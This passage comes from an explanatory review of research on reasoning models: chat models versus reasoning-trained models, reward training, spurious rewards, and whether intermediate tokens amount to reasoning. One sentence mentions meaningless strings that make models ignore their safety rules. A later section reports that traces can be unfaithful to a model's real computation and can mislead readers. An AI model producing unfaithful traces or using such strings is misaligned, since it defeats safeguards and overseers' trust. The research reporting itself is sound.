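| Gemini 1.5 Pro, one attempt | 1 | 426 | 104 | 63 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, vote over 200 | 4 | 460 | 118 | 75 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, 200 attempts with checking | 8 | 467 | 135 | 97 |
| o1-preview, one attempt | 7 | 428 | 131 | 95 |

On the AIME problem with 124 wrong votes, the single correct solution scored 98% in the checks, and the most common wrong answer scored 36%. A scaffold thus let a chat model match an early reasoning model, as the prompting view predicts.

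The budgets were far from equal, though. In the study's scaling experiments, Gemini checked each of 200 solutions 50 times, or 10,000 checks per problem, while o1-preview made one attempt. Gemini's lead on AIME is also only one problem, in one run. Zhao and colleagues used published scores for o1-preview. When they ran it themselves, it did worse on AIME (26% instead of 44%) but better on LiveBench Reasoning (77% instead of 67%), where it would have beaten Gemini's 69%.

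### Apple's puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), from Apple, came closer to an equal-budget test. It compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and R1 against DeepSeek-V3. It measured pass@k at equal numbers of tokens, so a model that wrote shorter answers got more attempts.

On MATH-500, the thinking and non-thinking versions did about equally well. The thinking versions were ahead on AIME 2024 and further ahead on AIME 2025. The gap could have grown because thinking helps more on harder problems, or because the models had seen fewer of the newer problems in training. People scored higher on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, which suggests that the 2025 exam wasn't harder.

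To avoid this ambiguity, the team used four puzzles whose size they could vary. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A solution for *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. The other three puzzles involved swapping checkers, ferrying people across a river and rearranging blocks. A simulator checked every move, and the team took 25 samples from each model at each size of each puzzle.

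On easy puzzles, the non-thinking versions did as well as the thinking ones or better, with fewer tokens. At medium difficulty, the thinking versions did better, even when the non-thinking versions had an equal token budget. On the hardest puzzles, neither version solved any. As puzzles approached the difficulty at which the thinking versions failed completely, those versions began to write shorter traces, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting a solution algorithm in the prompt did not help them on the Tower of Hanoi or the checkers puzzle.

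The result at medium difficulty matters most for the three views. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, so the chat models can't have failed to catch up because they chose the wrong attempt. Comparing these pairs probably understates the gap, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet has had reasoning training whether thinking is on or off, and DeepSeek-V3 may have learned from R1's outputs.

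### Output limits, impossible puzzles and newer models

Most of the criticism concerned the collapse on hard puzzles. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, made three main objections:

- Long solutions may not fit. At about 10 tokens per move, 12 disks need some 41,000 tokens and 13 disks need 82,000, more than the limit of 64,000. Models also sometimes broke off a long list of moves and wrote that they were doing so to keep the answer short.
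- Some puzzles had no solution. With a boat for three, six or more pairs of people can't cross the river under the rules, yet the models got zero for failing to do it.
- Models could solve the Tower of Hanoi in another form. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models usually got it right in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials.

In response, Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper, removing Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and river puzzles with six or more pairs. Accuracy still collapsed, because most models failed at much smaller sizes. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, and on the river puzzle accuracy collapsed at three pairs, which need only 11 moves. Lawsen also noted that most models failed before nine disks, far below the token limit. His program test shows that the models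 could state the procedure, but a program for such a famous puzzle may be easy to recall from training.

A small error rate can also produce a sudden collapse. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time has a 73% chance of completing 31 moves but only an 8% chance of completing 255. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tests this explanation on a version of the puzzle with randomly relabelled disks, and finds that accuracy falls as expected if random errors accumulate. It therefore attributes the collapse to these errors rather than to a failure of reasoning. This explanation fits the Tower of Hanoi better than the river puzzle, where models failed on much shorter solutions.

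By 2026, the dispute was partly about obsolete models. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI called Apple's results "wrong" and blamed a training quirk in older models. He said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards "do not suffer from this issue" and that it would be interesting to revisit the results. The article gives no new puzzle scores. Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher who doubts that the models learn general procedures, agreed that newer models appear to get further, though unevenly.

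*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) still reports sharp drops in accuracy on nine kinds of puzzle for models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. The models tested came before GPT-5.5, so the study doesn't test Bubeck's statement. It also doesn't compare them with non-thinking models.

These objections do little to weaken the result at medium difficulty, where the puzzles had solutions, the answers fitted within the limits and the thinking versions did better. If newer models no longer collapse, thinking now helps on a wider range of puzzles.

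### Where the gap closes

*Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared four chat models with five reasoning models on eight kinds of task. For each task, it compared the weakest model's best result from five attempts, as chosen by a perfect checker, with the best model's average on a single attempt. The gap was only 3.5 points on GPQA Diamond and 5.5 points on a test of spatial relationships, but it was large on AIME, olympiad mathematics and two classic hard problems in computer science.

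The small gap on GPQA is less impressive than it looks because the questions have only four options. Five independent random guesses would include the right answer 76% of the time, so a perfect checker gives a model credit for lucky guesses that no real system could pick out.

One of the computer science problems, finding the shortest route through a set of points (the travelling salesman problem), is more informative. Repeated calls raised GPT-4o's accuracy on small instances from 42% to 95%, almost as high as o1's. A program can use independent attempts without knowing the answer, because it only has to keep the shortest valid route. On large instances, even 256 calls brought no significant improvement. So for repeated calls to help, solutions must be easy to check and the chat model must produce a correct one reasonably often.

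The chat models in that study could write at most 4,096 tokens per answer, while R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write 65,536. Balachandran and colleagues also gave GPT-4o more steps in sequence by letting it revise its answer up to 32 times, with feedback from a critic that had seen the correct answer. On AIME 2025, these revisions helped less than independent attempts did. Few results bear on whether a chat model could match a reasoning model by writing more, and this one suggests that the chat model needs to learn how to use the extra steps.

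The pattern across tasks has lasted into 2026. Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), in *The Reasoning Tax*, compared reasoning and non-reasoning versions of newer models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They did not equalise tokens but divided the gain in accuracy by the increase in token use:

score = (gain in percentage points) / (tokens with reasoning ÷ tokens without).

A gain of five points for five times the tokens gives a score of 1. At medium effort, GPT-5.2's score was 8.0 on AIME 2025 but only 1.3 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. Across the models, the average score was highest for AIME, above 1 for programming and following precise instructions, and low for MMLU-Pro and GPQA. Similarly, OpenAI's 2024 appendix shows that o1's lead over GPT-4o varied by subject within GPQA, from 33 points in physics to only 8 in biology.

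Wani and colleagues caution that reasoning may not be the only difference between the reasoning and non-reasoning versions of a commercial model. On one benchmark, the non-reasoning version of Grok 4.20 wrote more tokens than the reasoning version (870,000 compared with 48,000), probably because of a fault such as an endless loop. The researchers had no non-reasoning version of the Gemini models to test.

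A chat model can thus match a reasoning model when the problem is easy, when it mainly requires knowledge, or when correct solutions are common enough to find and easy to recognise. On competition mathematics and puzzles of medium difficulty, it generally can't at the same token budget. This is evidence against the version of the token view in which only the total number of tokens matters, but not against the version that requires the model to use sequential steps well. The prompting view holds up as a claim about what a scaffold can achieve with a large enough budget, but not as a claim that training makes no difference at the same budget. The evidence best supports the training view, in the looser form that accepts training by imitation as well as by reward.

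## Does the training add an ability or bring out one already there?

On hard problems, a trained model usually beats a prompted one at the same token budget, but this doesn't show whether training added an ability or made existing behaviour more frequent. If reward training only makes existing behaviour more frequent, prompting and training differ in degree, because both make useful intermediate steps more likely, a prompt for one conversation and training for all of them. If training adds an ability, the two differ in kind, because no prompt could get the same results from the base model. That would support the view that training is what defines a reasoning model.

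### Success in one attempt and in many

Researchers usually study this question with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ,

and its score on a benchmark is the average over all the problems. Since nobody knows *p* exactly, researchers sample a larger number of answers *n*, count the correct ones *c*, and estimate

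pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* answers that contain no correct one. If 2 of 10 answers are correct and *k* is 3, then 56 of the 120 possible groups contain no correct answer, so pass@3 is 64/120, or 53%.

Suppose a base model solves every problem in a benchmark 2% of the time. After training, it solves half of them 90% of the time and never solves the rest. The two models then score as follows:

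| Attempts (*k*) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 45% |
| 10 | 18% | 50% |
| 35 | 51% | 50% |
| 256 | 99% | 50% |

The trained model is much more useful to someone who wants a single answer. But the base model overtakes it at 35 attempts and can solve nearly every problem with enough attempts, so in this example the training made the model reliable on some problems but left it unable to solve others that it could solve before.

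### Base models that catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found such crossings in real models. For mathematics, the paper mainly compared Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 base models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters with versions that other researchers had trained using GRPO, the algorithm behind R1-Zero. The training rewarded only correct answers. Both models in each pair got the same prompt, with no worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens per answer.

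The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as *k* reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a benchmark that includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at *k* = 128. Two models trained with other recipes, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-Qwen-32B, started nearly 30 points ahead on AIME 2024, but their base models eventually passed them too. The pattern was similar for programming, where a correct guess is very unlikely because the code has to pass every test.

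Yue and colleagues also compared which problems the models could solve. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a stretch of about 50 programming problems, another trained model solved 20, and its starting model solved all but one of those 20.

They then tested whether the trained model's solutions were already likely under the base model, using perplexity. For a response of *T* tokens to a question *x*, this is

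exp(−(1/*T*) × sum over *t* of log P(*yₜ* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *yₜ*₋₁)),

which is low when a model assigns high probability to the text. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's responses was about as low as on the more predictable of its own. This fits the idea that training concentrates on solutions the base model already tends to produce, though the test covered only two AIME problems with 16 responses from each model.

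In runs of their own, Yue and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level mathematics. The table gives its accuracy, in percent, on 821 other problems from the same set and on MATH500:

| GRPO steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
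| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Single-attempt accuracy rises steeply, while pass@256 changes little at first and then falls. Yue and colleagues say this narrows what the model can solve, but the evidence for narrowing is weaker than the evidence that pass@256 doesn't rise much. After 150 steps, the trained model was slightly ahead of the base model on MATH500. Models trained with three of the six algorithms they compared also ended marginally above the base model's pass@256 on the new Omni-MATH problems. The later decline may partly reflect overfitting, since between steps 300 and 450 single-attempt accuracy rose by 9 points on the training problems but by only 1 point on the new ones.

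Yue and colleagues got a different result from distillation. A Qwen model trained to imitate R1's traces scored well above its base model at every value of *k* they tested. They conclude that imitating a stronger teacher can add new ways of reasoning, while current reward training only makes a model better at finding the ones it already has. Distilled models were already a problem for any definition of "reasoning model" that requires reward training, and this result adds to it.

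### Right answers from wrong steps

A model that gets many attempts can be right by luck. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read some of the solutions themselves. They checked 25 of the hardest GSM8K problems that the base model had solved, and 24 had at least one solution with valid steps. For AIME, they first removed problems whose answers the model could sometimes guess without working them out. The base model had a valid solution to five of the six hard problems they could judge clearly.

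Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, checked far more solutions and reached a different conclusion. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if the final answer and the steps are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, one of the models that Yue and colleagues had tested, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. They checked each solution several times with an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from a later version of R1.

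With ordinary pass@k, the base model again caught up with the trained model. When the steps also had to be valid, the trained model stayed ahead at every *k* on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The 2025 result matters more because the exam took place after the base model's training data ended. The gap was smaller on MATH-500 and another set of competition problems, since the base model could solve most of them within a few attempts. On Minerva, the trained model showed no improvement.

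This is probably the best reply to Yue and colleagues, but it depends on one pair of models and an imperfect judge. The judge was trained on R1's traces, so it may also be more lenient towards solutions written in a similar style. However, Wen and colleagues confirmed some of its hardest judgements by hand.

They also offer a proof that rewarding answers alone can improve the steps. Suppose 20% of a model's traces are valid, and that valid traces lead to the right answer 90% of the time while invalid ones do so 10% of the time. The average reward is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, with a standard deviation of 0.44. Under GRPO, a valid trace has an average advantage of (0.9 − 0.26)/0.44, or about +1.46, and an invalid one about −0.36. Valid traces therefore become more common even though the reward depends only on the answer. The proof holds only if valid traces are more likely than invalid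 ones to reach the right answer and the base model already produces some valid traces. It explains how good reasoning becomes more frequent, which is compatible with the view that training brings out an ability already there.

### Sharpening the base model directly

If training only concentrates a model on its own most likely solutions, a program should be able to do the same without changing any weights. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling*. A base model assigns each complete response *x* a probability *p*(*x*). Their program aims to choose responses in proportion to *p*(*x*)ᵅ, where α is greater than 1. They used α = 4, which makes a response that was twice as likely as another 16 times as likely.

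Low-temperature sampling, a common method, applies the power to each token's probabilities separately, which can give different results. Suppose a response can begin with A or B. A leads to one possible response, with probability 0.4, and B leads to three, with probability 0.2 each. With α = 2, low-temperature sampling gives A a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and B, whose total probability is 0.6, a weight of 0.6² = 0.36, so it favors B. Sharpening whole responses gives A the same 0.16 but B only 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so it favors A, the start of the single most likely response. Karan and Du argue that this helps with reasoning, where a token can look promising but lead only to weak continuations.

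A program can't list every possible response, so Karan and Du use an approximation called the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm:

1. The base model writes a block of 192 tokens.
2. The program picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
3. The program accepts the new version *x*′ in place of the old version *x* with probability min(1, *p*(*x*′)ᵅ*q*(*x* | *x*′) / *p*(*x*)ᵅ*q*(*x*′ | *x*)), where *q* is the probability of proposing one version from the other.
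4. After ten such attempts, the model writes the next block.

Karan and Du call this power sampling. It uses no correct answers, outside judge or extra training. The table gives single-response accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in percent. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems, and the GRPO version had trained on competition mathematics:

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
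| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low-temperature sampling | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Power sampling nearly matched reward training in mathematics and did better at programming. Lowering the temperature, without any of the rewriting, raised accuracy on MATH500 by 19 points, which was most of the gain. Ordinary sampling settings, like an unsuitable template, can therefore make training's contribution look larger than it is. Power sampling also kept the base model's variety over repeated attempts, and its pass@k was higher than GRPO's for every *k* above 1.

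The largest reported advantage over GRPO is less convincing. On HumanEval, Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, scored 73.2% with power sampling and 13.4% after GRPO training. But it scored 21.3% with neither method, so the GRPO training, which used mathematics, had made it worse at programming.

Power sampling generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as an ordinary response. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) proposes an approximation that needs less computation. Both methods move computation from training to use, much as Wang and Zhou's chain-of-thought decoding does. Power sampling's final responses on MATH500 averaged only 679 tokens, close to the 671 of the GRPO version. The experiment therefore shows that sampling can replace a modest amount of reward training on short solutions, but not that it could produce the traces of thousands of tokens that R1-Zero learned to write.

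### Steering a base model

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to separate knowing how to take a kind of step, such as checking a result, from knowing when to take it. They sorted the sentences in a trained model's traces into 5 to 15 kinds, based on the model's internal activity. For each kind, they trained a steering vector, a list of numbers that makes such steps more likely when added to the base model's internal activity.

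In the resulting hybrid, the base model writes the text while the trained model reads along. Where both models would choose the same next token, the base model continues undisturbed. Where they disagree, the trained model's internal activity determines which steering vector the program applies. Venhoff and colleagues measured how much of the gap in accuracy this closed:

share recovered = (hybrid − base) / (trained − base).

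Steering raised a 32-billion-parameter base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 69.5% to 95.5%. The version trained by reward scored 97.2%, so steering recovered about 94% of the gap. Across four reward-trained models and three sets of problems, steering recovered an average of about 76% of the gap, although the program steered only 5–12% of the tokens. For models trained to imitate traces, the average was about 11%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reward training mainly teaches a model when to use steps it can already take, whereas imitation also changes the steps themselves.

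Control experiments suggest that the particular vectors matter. In two reward-trained models, choosing the kind of step at random cut recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. Replacing the vectors with random ones of the same size made the hybrid worse than the base model.

For the models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, steering recovered only about half the gap on the two sets of competition problems, which is below the average. The rest could be new ability, or something that a handful of vectors can't capture. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge the same ambiguity in the low recovery for distilled models. The hybrid also needs the trained model at every token, so the experiment doesn't show that the base model could do equally well with a better prompt. If knowing when to check an answer or try another approach is part of reasoning, reward training did add an ability, even though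 the base model could already do each step.

### Habits that training can build on

The same training can have very different results in different base models. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained two models of 3 billion parameters on Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. From 25, 30, 3 and 4, for instance, they can make 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with low scores. After 250 steps of the same reinforcement learning, Qwen-2.5-3B solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%.

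Gandhi and colleagues attribute the difference to four behaviors: checking results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting intermediate goals and working backwards from the target. Before the reinforcement learning, Qwen did all of these more often than Llama. To test whether the behaviors caused the difference, the researchers trained Llama to imitate Countdown solutions that contained them, then repeated the reinforcement learning. This time Llama matched or exceeded Qwen.

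Llama improved as much after imitating solutions that used the habits but reached wrong answers as it did after imitating correct ones. When the examples contained only placeholder tokens, matched in length to the real solutions, Llama stayed at around 30–35%. This counts against any version of the token view in which length alone is enough.

When the examples contained all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking, while working backwards and setting intermediate goals became rarer. Reward can thus change how often a model uses each habit, but it can strengthen only those that the model sometimes uses in a successful attempt.

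The researchers also continued Llama's pre-training on mathematical text from the web, filtered to emphasise the four habits. This too let Llama match Qwen's later improvement, so the habits don't have to come from Countdown itself. These experiments cover only one game and two small models, but they help explain why a training method that works on one base model can fail on another. According to Lambert, reinforcement learning for reasoning seems to have become practical only with leading models from about 2024 onwards, which suggests that earlier models lacked the underlying capability.

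### Rewards unrelated to the correct answer

If training mostly brings out what is already there, even a poor reward might be enough. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards that carried little or no information about the correct answer. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose as follows:

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
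| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (rewards assigned at random) | 21.4 |
| The required answer format | 13.8 |

Training with random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. The effect didn't appear in Llama or OLMo2 (an openly documented family of models), which improved little or got worse with random rewards.

A random reward carries no information about which answers are right, so something else has to push the model in a useful direction. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* points to the clip function in GRPO, which limits how much an update can change a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't reach the upper limit of 1.08, but it can reach the lower limit of 0.72. Clipping therefore restrains decreases in common tokens but not increases,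 while a rare token with a probability of 0.01 can reach both limits. As a result, common behaviour can become more common even when random rewards push equally hard in both directions.

In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one such behaviour was writing program code as part of the working. Lambert, who worked on the study, reports in the Interconnects post *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that the share of solutions using code rose from about 65% to over 90% under spurious rewards. Solutions with code were more often correct, so this increase raised the score. A model that doesn't write code in its working, or does so badly, would gain nothing from the same training.

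In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation: Qwen's training data already contained the test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem exactly for 54.6% of them and gave the correct answer for 53.6%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark released in 2025, after the Qwen model, Qwen reproduced none of the problems and answered only 2% correctly.

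Wu and colleagues then wrote a program that generates new arithmetic expressions, so that no model could have seen the answers. On these problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse. This is good evidence that results on MATH-500 exaggerate what random rewards can do. Memory may not explain the whole effect, because habits such as writing code may also help less with long arithmetic expressions.

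With correct rewards, the model improved beyond what Wu and colleagues took to be the base model's ceiling. In their MATH-500 tests, they used the base model's pass@16 as a plausible upper bound. Yue and colleagues allowed 128 to 1,024 attempts, a much higher limit, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

Prompts can produce similar gains without any training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by some of the same researchers, reports that a prompt with no relevant content raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 accuracy by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, close to the gain from random rewards. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that claims that reinforcement learning improves reasoning should at least show that it beats worked examples or a step-by-step prompt, since these are easy to try. Much of the apparent gain from training Qwen models might not pass that test.

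Researchers still disagree about why random rewards produce gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) suggests that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is, and does not let the model learn from the reward. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) follows the contamination explanation and examines how such training switches Qwen2.5 to memorised answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review from October, considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping. It also notes that the gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025.

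The effect may not be limited to Qwen either. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards on OLMo-2 to test what a model can already achieve without feedback about correctness. Two versions of the model responded differently even when they trained on the same responses and random rewards, which suggests that the result depends heavily on the starting model. In all these explanations, the gain comes from a habit or memory the model already had. They don't show that correct rewards work in the same way, and on Wu and colleagues' new problems correct rewards clearly did more.

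### Longer training and larger models

Yue and colleagues suggest why reward training might keep a model close to its base model. A program learning Go can start from random moves and still discover new strategies, because the number of legal moves is limited. A language model has a vast number of possible texts to choose from, nearly all of them nonsense. It needs its pre-training to produce anything worth rewarding, but that pre-training also keeps its output close to what the base model could already produce. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer training or better exploration would move it further from the base model.

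Some longer runs suggest that training can add an ability. ProRL, a 2025 experiment with prolonged reinforcement learning, concluded that longer training expands what a model can solve. It suggested that earlier studies may have used too narrow a range of problems and stopped too soon. Wen and colleagues report that ProRL found new patterns of reasoning but also acknowledged some loss in pass@k. They also cite AceReason-Nemotron, another 2025 project, which found significant improvements in pass@k for values of *k* up to 1,024, including a lasting lead on recent programming problems.

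*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reward training makes simple sub-tasks more reliable until the model can combine them into solutions it did not produce before. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a base model gets each one right 60% of the time. It would complete all 20 about once in 27,000 attempts, and its pass@256 would be less than 1%. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model would solve the problem 36% of the time. The base model could already do each step, but it was very unlikely to complete the whole solution in the number of attempts researchers normally use.

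This example also shows why pass@k can't settle whether training adds a new kind of ability, since the answer depends on the number of attempts. Almost any successful training seems to add an ability when the model gets one attempt, but no training could add one when attempts are unlimited, because a base model that gives every token some probability would eventually write every solution. A claim that the base model "already could" solve a problem therefore needs to include the number of attempts.

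Reward training still needs some successes to learn from. Developers can provide these through a curriculum, a planned order of problems in which success on easier ones makes harder ones solvable. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) concludes that this can extend a model's reasoning beyond its base model's. If so, the limit that Yue and colleagues observed comes from particular training recipes, not from reward training itself.

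It is unclear how far the findings from small models apply to the most capable systems. Wen and colleagues note that the cost of training has kept most studies to models of up to 32 billion parameters. The amount of training differs too. The longest of Yue and colleagues' own runs in the table used 450 steps with 128 problems each and 8 responses per problem, or about 460,000 responses. DeepSeek used more than ten times as many to train R1-Zero, and started from a much larger base model. A larger base model solves more problems before training, so training has more correct responses to reward, and a longer run has more time to combine those successes.

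The dependence on the starting model probably carries over, since it follows from how the training works, but the ceiling may not. Developers also rarely use reward alone. R1's training alternated between imitation and reward. If imitation adds new kinds of steps, as Yue and Venhoff suggest, later reward training can build on those as well. Comparing a finished commercial model with its base model would then measure the combined effect of several stages, and outsiders usually can't sample from the base model. Olmo 3 Think, an open model with 32 billion parameters, is an exception. Lambert reports that its developers published checkpoints and data for every stage, including a final training run of nearly four weeks on 220 graphics processors, so researchers can measure what each stage added.

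## Does the intermediate text have to be reasoning?

The kind of reward training DeepSeek used scores a response's final answer and layout, but not its intermediate steps. Most descriptions of reasoning models still call those steps reasoning. Some researchers consider this a serious mistake and have tested the assumption by training models on intermediate text that is wrong, scrambled or about a different problem.

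### The case against the word

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept that models answer more accurately when they write intermediate tokens first, but object to treating those tokens as a record of how the model reached its answer. They ask whether the text leads to the solution in any logical way, beyond changing the probabilities of later tokens. They leave aside whether models reason as people do.

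They mainly argue that such a reward doesn't directly favour a sound derivation over a flawed one with the same answer. They suggest that the text often reads like human working because the training data contains so much of it, and that the resemblance may fade as developers use more reward training.

This argument shows that the steps aren't guaranteed to be valid, but it doesn't show that they are invalid. When guessing rarely works, valid steps may be the most reliable way to reach a correct answer. If so, rewarding correct answers makes valid steps more common, according to a proof by Wen and colleagues.

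The critics make a related point about R1-Zero's "aha moment". A person usually says "aha" just after something in their mind has changed, but when a model generates the word, the next forward pass differs from the previous one only in having one more token in its input. That is correct, but one token can change the text that follows even if it doesn't reflect an insight. In the s1 experiments, for example, the word "Wait" turned a drop in the model's science score into a gain.

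Kambhampati and colleagues also distinguish between text that helps the model and text that explains the answer to a reader. Members of the group trained models on different kinds of traces and asked people to rate the traces. R1's long, meandering traces produced the most accurate models but got the lowest ratings for clarity and usefulness. In another of the group's experiments, people who could not check an answer themselves were more likely to accept it, even when it was wrong, if they also saw a trace or a summary of one. Kambhampati and colleagues therefore recommend that users check the solution and ignore the trace.

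They cite R1 as an example of readability reducing accuracy, because accuracy fell when DeepSeek trained its model on readable traces. Accuracy did fall in the first readable version, R1-Dev1, but that version had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning. The finished R1, which also produces readable traces, scored slightly higher than R1-Zero on the 2024 AIME.

In place of "reasoning", the critics tentatively suggest thinking of intermediate tokens as an addition to the prompt. For a task *T*, there may be some text *A* that makes a model more likely to succeed:

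P(model solves *T* given *T* + *A*) > P(model solves *T* given *T* alone).

Training then teaches the model to write a suitable *A* for each task. Under this description, *A* doesn't have to make sense to a person, and researchers have already found meaningless strings that make models ignore their safety rules. The idea combines the prompting and training views, since the model learns to write its own prompt.

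The critics' position is narrower than their paper's title, which calls on researchers to "stop anthropomorphizing" the tokens. They accept that a trace can have a readable meaning, but say that users can't rely on it. They also exclude commands that a model sends to other software, such as a search engine, because the software has to be able to process them.

### The opposing view

In July 2026, Quanta Magazine put the question to researchers on both sides. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said the evidence shows that writing intermediate text improves results, that the text isn't necessarily faithful to what happens inside the model, and that much of it isn't useful and can be removed. Pavel Izmailov, who worked on Anthropic's first reasoning models, doubted that reinforcement learning gives models any incentive to write faithful traces.

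Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagreed. "The whole point is that the model is reasoning like a human would," he said. He cited the company's May 2026 solution to the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, and said anyone could read the chain of thought. But OpenAI had published a rewritten summary, which two human experts produced with the help of another of its models. The proof shows what the model can achieve, but readers can't tell from the summary whether the original tokens formed a valid derivation.

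Kambhampati doesn't dispute such results. His working hypothesis is that the model performs "approximate retrieval" from its training data, and that the intermediate tokens help the way mumbling related words can jog a person's memory. Bubeck thinks it is more productive to discuss what models can do than to qualify it with explanations of how they do it. They partly address different questions, since Bubeck's evidence is about the models' answers and Kambhampati's is about the intermediate text.

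Intermediate text is useful if writing it improves the answer, valid if its steps logically lead to the answer, and faithful if it describes the computation that produced the answer. Most of the experiments below test whether text has to be valid to be useful. Faithfulness is much harder to test, because researchers would need to know what the model computed.

### Dots, pauses and counting

If intermediate tokens helped only by adding forward passes, any tokens would work equally well. Wei and colleagues tested this in their 2022 paper on chain-of-thought prompting. They replaced the steps in their worked examples with a row of dots, so that the model wrote dots before its answer. Its accuracy was about the same as when it answered directly.

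Transformer theory helps explain this result. The dots are the same whatever the problem, so the network could process all of them at once. The dots let it do more work on different parts of a problem in parallel, but they can't record the result of one step for use in the next, as a written "carry 1" does. Dots should therefore help only when the work can be divided into independent parts, and only if the model has learned to use them.

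Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman confirmed this in 2024 in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*. They trained small transformers to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero, a task in which a network can check many combinations independently. Models trained to write dots before answering could solve lists that models answering immediately could not solve reliably. But the models learned to use the dots only when their training also included examples with the checks written out in a form suited to parallel work, and ordinary step-by-step examples were not enough.

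*Think before you speak* (Goyal et al., 2023) introduced pause tokens, which also required training. A pause token has no meaning of its own, and the program ignores the model's output until after the last pause. A model with 1 billion parameters improved on eight of nine tasks when both its pre-training and its later training included pauses. The gain was 18 points on a test of finding answers in a passage, but only 1 point on GSM8K. Adding pauses only in the later training gave mixed results.

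More recent models can benefit somewhat from filler without extra training. In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models competition problems followed by a meaningless count from 1 upwards, and had them answer immediately. The filler raised the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on fairly easy problems from 45% to 51%. Repeating the problem several times had a similar effect. It is unclear where large models acquire this ability, since their developers publish little about their training.

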